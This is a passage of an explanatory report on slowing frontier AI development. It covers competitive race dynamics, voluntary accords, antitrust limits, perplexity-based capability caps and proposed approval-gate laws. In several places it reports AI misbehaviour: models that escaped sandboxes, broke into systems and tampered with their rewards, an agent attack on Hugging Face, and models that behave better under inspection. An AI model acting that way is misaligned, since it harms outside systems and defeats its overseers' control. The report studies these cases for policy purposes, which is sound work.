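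Toner's standard is the better one if a company knows what it still has to fix. In that case 11 days might be enough and six months might be wasteful. But a developer under market pressure can persuade itself too soon that it has met the standard. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that competing companies can stop some work for days or weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would wait long enough to fall behind its competitors.

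### Should a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Amodei argues for continuing because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it and supports laws that would bind every developer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects this kind of reasoning. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", UA.News reported.

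A developer at the frontier can do safety research that would be difficult elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. An outside group would have struggled to run this experiment without the company's models and training tasks. Plenty of other safety research doesn't need such access, and a developer that had left the frontier could continue it.

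Frontier developers also influence one another's safety work. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted an investigation that found three break-ins by Anthropic's own models. The two companies later built similar systems for catching agents that try to escape. Smaller companies might influence the leaders this way too, but the leaders have more reason to study a failure in a system like their own.

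However, one more strong competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five equally matched teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75% when no team knows its own or any other team's capability and the teams are strongly opposed to each other. But that model treats the teams as alike, and the argument for staying in the race is that the careful developer is safer than the rest.

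Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are equally likely to finish first. One is careful and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first, while each of the others has a 30% chance. The overall risk is 26%. If the careful developer leaves and the others don't change, the risk rises to 30%. Leaving lowers the overall risk only if it gets the other four to reduce their average risk below 26%, whether by easing the pressure on them or through the safety research that the departing developer gives away.

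If the careful developer's risk were really 25%, the overall risk with it in the race would be 29%, and its departure would reduce that risk if the others improved by only a little more than one percentage point. The case for staying therefore depends heavily on the developer being much safer than its rivals, which its own leaders are badly placed to judge.

Commercial pressure makes an unbiased judgement harder still. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, and those shareholders would lose heavily if it stopped competing. Nolan observes that the leading companies seem to be competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. According to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might adjust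 its pace, possibly together with other developers, though he recognised that some might not agree.

A developer that wants others to trust its reasons for staying in the AI race could state in advance what evidence would make it leave, and let someone outside the company judge that evidence. Anthropic's old promise to pause met part of that standard, because it didn't depend on Anthropic being ahead of its competitors.

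## Norms and voluntary agreements between developers

A developer deciding whether to slow down wants to know if its rivals will do the same. A norm gives it some reason to expect they will, and an agreement gives it a stronger one. Neither requires new legislation, but developers found in 2026 that existing law might forbid such an agreement.

### How a norm works

A norm against outrunning safety work exists only if developers and the people around them expect roughly the same behaviour from one another. The expectation has to be specific enough for people to recognise a breach. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague, because any company can say it does. "Don't use a model internally until an outsider has tested it" is clearer, though someone still has to check whether the company follows it.

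The penalties come from people the developer depends on. Staff can refuse a project or leave, funders can withhold money, customers can go elsewhere, and other researchers can stop collaborating. In 2018, for instance, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the American military, and Google let the contract lapse.

In a made-up example, suppose that skipping a safety step would earn a company $10 billion, but there is a 50% chance that others would find out and the company would lose $8 billion in business and staff. The expected loss is $4 billion, which isn't enough to deter the company. If its managers would also give up $7 billion to avoid the danger, the total of $11 billion outweighs the gain, and they follow the norm. Managers who see no danger would skip the step unless the loss from being found out rose above $20 billion.

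The penalty for breaking a norm is probably smaller for the least cautious developers. People who worry about AI tend not to work for these companies or invest in them, so the companies have fewer such people to lose. Norms therefore have the least effect on the developers that others most want to restrain. A supplier, lender or large customer who shares the concern can still put pressure on them.

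### Norms, pledges and agreements

A norm applies even to developers that have promised nothing, while a public pledge covers only the developer that makes it. Critics can hold the developer to what it wrote, but the developer can withdraw the pledge, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

In an agreement between firms, each promises to hold back if the others do. Such an agreement suits a stag hunt like the earlier one, in which a country needed to be about 46% sure that its rival would hold back. A norm or a pledge might make a doubtful rival that confident, but an agreement that each side can check is more likely to.

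### Two cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses into them. Nobody had the legal power to enforce this, yet scientists around the world appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. The next year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

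The norm against gene-edited babies failed. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create them until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines forbade it, but with no clear penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans, and a few had objected privately, but none had spoken out publicly. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, which may deter others but couldn't undo the edits.

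Several conditions differed. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the letter's signers included some of the scientists best able to do them. By 2018 cheap gene-editing tools had put embryo editing within reach of many more people, so a single person who disagreed could go ahead. Berg's letter listed particular experiments and proposed a conference to decide what to do next, whereas the 2015 statement had no end date, and in 2017 the American national academies said in a report that clinical trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. Researchers in 1974 also depended on funders and journals that took the concern seriously, while Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately avoided oversight.

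Only a few companies can take the next step in frontier AI, which makes it similar to the 1974 case. But as in the 2018 case, they can work in secret and may expect admiration if they succeed. Scientists also gave up much less under the 1974 moratorium than AI companies would in a slowdown, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and the biotechnology industry hardly existed.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

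In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and attributes it to the leading labs. Who made the statement matters because an employee's signature doesn't commit an employer.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

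Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing progress didn't mean halting training.

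Three rivals responded favourably the same day. Elon Musk of xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, shared the essay with the words "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That is a good reason to expect developers to fix faults that hurt customers, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix faults that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

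On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

| Statement | What it promised | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing on an employer's behalf | Nobody | None for the employer |
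| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The evaluators | Reputation and the trust of staff |
| Altman's reply | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | The evaluators | Reputation and the trust of staff |
| Musk's and Hassabis's replies | General support | Nobody, without a specific commitment | Some embarrassment |
| Zuckerberg's reply | No joint slowdown | Nothing to check | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | The auditor | Reputation and political favour, but no legal penalty |

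None of these statements sets a capability level that a company would not exceed or a length of time it would wait. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company had good reason to be exact. Anthropic did postpone a training run in November, but it hadn't promised its rivals that it would.

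### How far embedded evaluators have got

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. They would also help verify a pause, because someone at the company every day could see whether a training run had stopped.

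By early December, public evidence showed that outsiders had reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that evaluators were working permanently inside either company. METR and Redwood Research's October review at OpenAI was only a pilot. METR has also written a report on Anthropic, but only a redacted version is public. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, suspects that the full version includes the kind of figures on Anthropic's pre-training progress that OpenAI has since published about its own models.

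Bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator that can order a bank to change. Evaluators invited by an AI company can report what they find, as far as their terms allow, but they can't stop a training run. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to give evaluators the same access.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something closer to an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first of its two principles is to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned.

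Their second principle is an approval gate at each capability threshold. For the first threshold they would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They want shared standards so that the more cautious developers don't fall behind.

They think the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and check what probability, p, it gave to each token that really came next. For a text of N tokens:

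log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models score lower on both measures.

The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores, although competitors can see from them where it stands. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives several of them. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to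 47% at 0.76.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they are better at monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

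Perplexity also has no obvious human equivalent. In 2022 Redwood Research found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did, although those models were far less capable than people at most work. A perplexity limit could hold AI capability at a fixed level, but society would need other evidence to judge how far that level was above society's own.

### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

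Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters and make the same total error of 200. One company splits the text into 250 tokens, for a log-perplexity (error per token) of 0.80, and the other splits it into 200, for a log-perplexity of 1.00. If the limit were 0.90, only the first company would have crossed it. Dividing the error by the number of characters would give both 0.2. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests a similar correction using bytes, the units in which computers store text.

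A shared standard would also need a text that every developer could be tested on and none had trained on. OpenAI measured its scores on its own private code, which other companies can't normally use. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly only because OpenAI gave it access and both companies split text in the same way. The model scored 0.819, thezvi reports.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be extremely capable. Companies might find subtler tricks, and an outsider would probably need to inspect the training to catch them.

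Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, such as learning to reason at length before answering. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was much more capable.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress, though the remaining pace could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the current one.

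In the earlier worked example, the next capability level was three months away and the safety work took six. At half the pace, developers would reach that level just as the safety work finished. At three-quarters of the pace, they would reach it after four months, two months before the safety work finished. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading closed models, especially since a limit would push developers to put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

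Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities directly, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. Direct tests would catch improvements that perplexity misses, though they can overlook an ability nobody thought to test for. A limit based on both perplexity and direct tests would be harder to evade.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In the classic case, rival companies agree to produce less so that prices rise. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI development can look similar, because competitors would be restricting output or innovation together. Customers might pay the same subscription price for a weaker model than they would have gotten under competition.

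American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks this rule is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation, because a deal between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

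A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that competitors couldn't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who say that racing is too dangerous would have to explain why their case is different.

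David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks antitrust law allows developers to make agreements to prevent a catastrophe. Clubic reports his view that such agreements increase output and support competition. He relies on a doctrine that allows a restriction if it serves a legitimate joint project. His argument would be strongest if the developers were working together on a safety problem and delayed releases only until they had solved it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers should have emphasised common safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

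Lawyers are much less worried about other kinds of cooperation. Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful for developers to run joint safety tests and share information about threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out matters such as prices, output and strategic plans. The statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates, as they would under Pachocki's common limits.

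Each company may still decide on its own to slow down, because the prohibition applies to agreements. But a developer that wants to hold back only if its rivals do needs some assurance from them, and giving that assurance is legally risky.

Cooperation on safety can also hold safety back. Several carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI companies could likewise agree on a common safety standard and promise not to exceed it.

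### The class action against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. They describe the essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as the acceptance.

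The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety, but they object to rival companies deciding this among themselves. They have no complaint about the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The companies' strongest defence may be that they hadn't agreed on anything definite. "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to a limit or a date. The vagueness that made the September statements weak as promises therefore helps the companies in court. If other developers formally accepted a common perplexity limit, plaintiffs in a similar suit would have much better evidence of an agreement.

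SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and relied on an arbitration clause, but the plaintiffs objected (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused the separation. The court had not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. Plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even an uncertain claim may make companies wary of talking to one another.

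### What an exemption would have to say

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. They may have had different activities in mind. Companies can give evaluators access without an exemption, but a joint limit on capabilities might need one. A waiver that covered only conversations might leave the resulting agreement unprotected.

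AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance.

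Guidance would help with joint tests and shared warnings, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing over a slowdown. Only Congress could reliably protect an agreement from private lawsuits. To meet the objections, a law would have to:

- name the decisions that companies may make together, such as when to train or release a model above a stated capability level;
- exclude prices, wages and the division of customers;
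- require someone independent to approve each limit and check the safety evidence for it;
- let new companies join on the same terms;
- allow any company to adopt stricter safeguards than the rest;
- expire unless Congress renewed it.

Independent approval matters most for answering Ferguson's objection. Without it, the leading companies could set a limit just above their own best models, keep selling those models, and stop a newcomer from offering anything better.

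An exemption would allow an agreement but would not require anyone to join it. Zuckerberg's reply suggests that Meta might see no need to join, and a company that stayed out would gain more on the others the longer they waited.

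## Laws that bind every developer in a country

A national law binds every developer in the country, whether or not its managers believe that AI is dangerous. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can decline to join and get ahead while the others wait. Law is therefore the natural remedy for a developer that sees no risk, since promises from its rivals and disapproval from other researchers are unlikely to stop it.

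A law also reduces how much money a company loses by being cautious. In an earlier example, a company would deploy a system at any risk of catastrophe below 15%, partly because waiting would lose it $5 billion of business to a competitor. If the competitor had to wait too, the company would keep that business, and the highest risk it would accept would fall to 10%. That is still far above society's limit of 0.5%, so the law has to set a safety standard as well as make everyone wait equally long.

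A law can require developers to get permission first, whereas the penalties for breaking a norm come after the breach. A legal duty to wait also avoids the antitrust problem, because competitors who obey the same statute haven't made an agreement with one another.

### Four legal tools

Legislators can choose between four main tools, or combine them:

- Disclosure duties make a developer publish its safety plans or report incidents.
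- Audits let an outsider check the developer's safeguards against a standard.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm it has caused.
- Approval gates make the developer wait until someone has accepted the evidence that its next step is safe.

| Tool | When it takes effect | Can it stop a premature step? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before or after the step | Only if outsiders put pressure on the developer |
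| Audit | Before or after the step | Only if the developer has to pass before continuing |
| Liability | After harm | Only if the developer fears the cost enough to wait |
| Approval gate | Before the step | Yes |

Disclosure gives regulators, staff and rivals facts they would otherwise lack. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds companies' risk reports enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. But he doubts anyone could write reporting requirements that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. He has a similar worry about audits, because the leading developers already test their models and a test doesn't by itself prevent a release.

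Liability law is suited to harm that is limited and easy to trace. If a company's AI agents kept breaking into other firms' computers, each lawsuit would give the company another reason to contain them better. But if developers lost control of AI, there might be no working court to order a payment. Victims have less to prove under strict liability than under negligence rules. They must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company failed to take reasonable care. The European Union's strict liability rules begin on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

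### How an approval gate works

Take the developer from the first example, whose best system is at capability level 60 and whose safety range ends at 70. It wants to train a system at 85. With a full approval gate, it would have to go through five steps:

1. Before training, the developer submits a safety case. It sets out what the system will probably be able to do, how staff will contain it, and which test results would make them stop.
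2. A neutral body, with nothing to gain from the system's release, checks the evidence and runs its own tests on earlier models.
3. The body approves the run, refuses it, or approves a smaller one that should end at 70.
4. After training, the developer submits new test results and waits for permission to use the system internally.
5. It applies again before releasing the system to customers.

The decision about training is the hardest, because the body has to judge a system that doesn't exist yet. It could require the developer to pause at set points during the run and submit new results.

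Reviewers would approve some unsafe steps and refuse some safe ones. Suppose ten of every 100 proposed steps are unsafe, and the reviewers catch eight of those but also refuse nine of the 90 safe ones. Review then lowers the number of unsafe steps that go ahead from ten to two, and delays nine safe ones. If the reviewers rely on the same flawed tests as the developers, they might catch only two of the unsafe steps and still delay nine safe ones.

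The law's effect also depends on what happens when the body misses its deadline for answering an application. If the application is then approved automatically, a shortage of staff makes approval a formality, but if the developer has to keep waiting, the same shortage causes an open-ended pause.

### Aircraft, reactors and AI models

Amodei wants safety rules to be mandatory for AI developers, as they are in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour.

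Nuclear licensing is a closer model for AI training. Under the traditional American procedure, a power company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Regulators decide on the building permit before anything dangerous exists, as they would when deciding whether to allow a training run.

The comparison with aircraft fails mainly because there are no agreed safety tests for AI. Engineers know how metal fatigues, and they can bend a wing until it breaks. But no accepted test shows that a powerful AI system won't try to escape its developer's control, and there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that it will from test results. An AI model might also behave better because it is being inspected, which an aircraft can't do. And a company can give a model new tools the day after it is approved, while an approved aircraft design stays much the same.

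In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable for this reason. He still wants governments to have the power to block a model because, although he sees many huge problems with it, he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh their own profits against the public's risk.

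Until better tests exist, a regulator could start with safeguards that people already know how to inspect. It could check whether a developer monitors all its training runs, whether its sandboxes withstand a determined attack, and how quickly it can shut a model down. OpenAI's monitoring had missed some training runs before July 2026, and an inspector could have found that without any theory of how AI systems form goals. Such checks would reveal little about whether a much more capable system was trying to deceive everyone.

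Even an experienced regulator can depend too much on the company it supervises. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would be strongly tempted to do the same, because AI developers employ so many of the experts.

### The laws already passed

Most existing laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure. They generally cover developers based on how many calculations it takes to train a model.

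| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Dates | Maximum fine | Can it block a step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ calculations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
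| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of models above its threshold have to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers don't need approval to release a model, but the Commission can order it off the European market afterwards. Research and testing before a model reaches the market mostly fall outside the Act, so it offers little protection against a dangerous training run.

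California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it relied on disclosure instead of the detailed technical requirements in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

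SB 53 resembles a weak gate in one respect, because a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own published framework. A promise in that framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready therefore has some legal force. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can also put its more demanding promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use.

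New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped that rule and closely follows SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

California has since turned to audits. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The office of its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, presents it as the first of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. An approval gate would need auditors like these to judge safety cases, though neither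 law creates one.

Fixed training thresholds will also miss more models as training methods improve. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The new model would fall well below the American thresholds and only just above the European one.

### What a fine can deter

Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion considers skipping a safeguard. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. If the company has an even chance of paying it, the expected cost is $750 million. Skipping the safeguard is profitable if it earns the company more than that, for example by getting a product to market a few months earlier.

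If the gain were $2 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover wouldn't be enough, even if it were certain. With a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, or 8% of turnover. For the $10 billion gain in the earlier deployment example, it would have to exceed $20 billion, or 40% of turnover, at the same odds.

State fines are far smaller. A company of this size takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so the fine itself is hardly a deterrent. SB 53 may still influence the company through bad publicity or because its lawyers insist on obeying the law.

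A fine of a given size deters companies more when regulators catch more breaches, which embedded evaluators and whistleblower protection can help them do. Unlike a fine, an order to stop doesn't need to match the company's expected profit, as long as the state can enforce it, for instance by having a data centre cut off the company's computing power.

### No federal law by December 2026

As of 4 December, lawmakers had still not agreed on what a federal AI law should contain, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They also disagreed about whether it should pre-empt (override) state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

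The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models.

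Other proposals would let the government stop a model. Senators have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a full approval requirement. Developers would need a new federal department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, and some reckless violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The act remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

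The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower, and its wording leaves gaps. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to other people, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Those limits might exclude OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, involved an unreleased model, and became public two days before the bill was introduced. The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model wouldn't qualify on the day of its release.

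Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Public opinion may help them win some of those votes, since 64% of Americans in a September poll cited by AP thought AI was developing too fast.

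The executive branch has shown that it can interrupt access to a model without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The order took effect quickly, but nobody submitted a safety case and outsiders couldn't judge the reasons for it.

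### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026) set out an early outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would apply only to developers at or near the frontier and has five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
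- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help make future frontier models more capable.
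- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The testing and pacing principles amount to an approval gate, with the risk assessments as evidence. The power to block covers training and internal use, so it would apply to premature steps that existing American laws leave to the developer. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Diario TI notes that a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, but that he proposes no values for them.

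The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. It would give people time to study a new model before it influenced its successor. The need is already real. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

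A 90-day wait would close the three-month gap in the earlier worked example if all capabilities research stopped in the meantime. But developers could keep working with human researchers and older models, so the real delay would be shorter. Lifland estimates that with the proposed wait, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. These medians are uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in smaller steps.

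Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, with an exception for safety work. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He would prefer a longer wait and a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce such a limit by counting chips, without judging whether a safety case was sound. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which would let a developer with better safeguards keep going.

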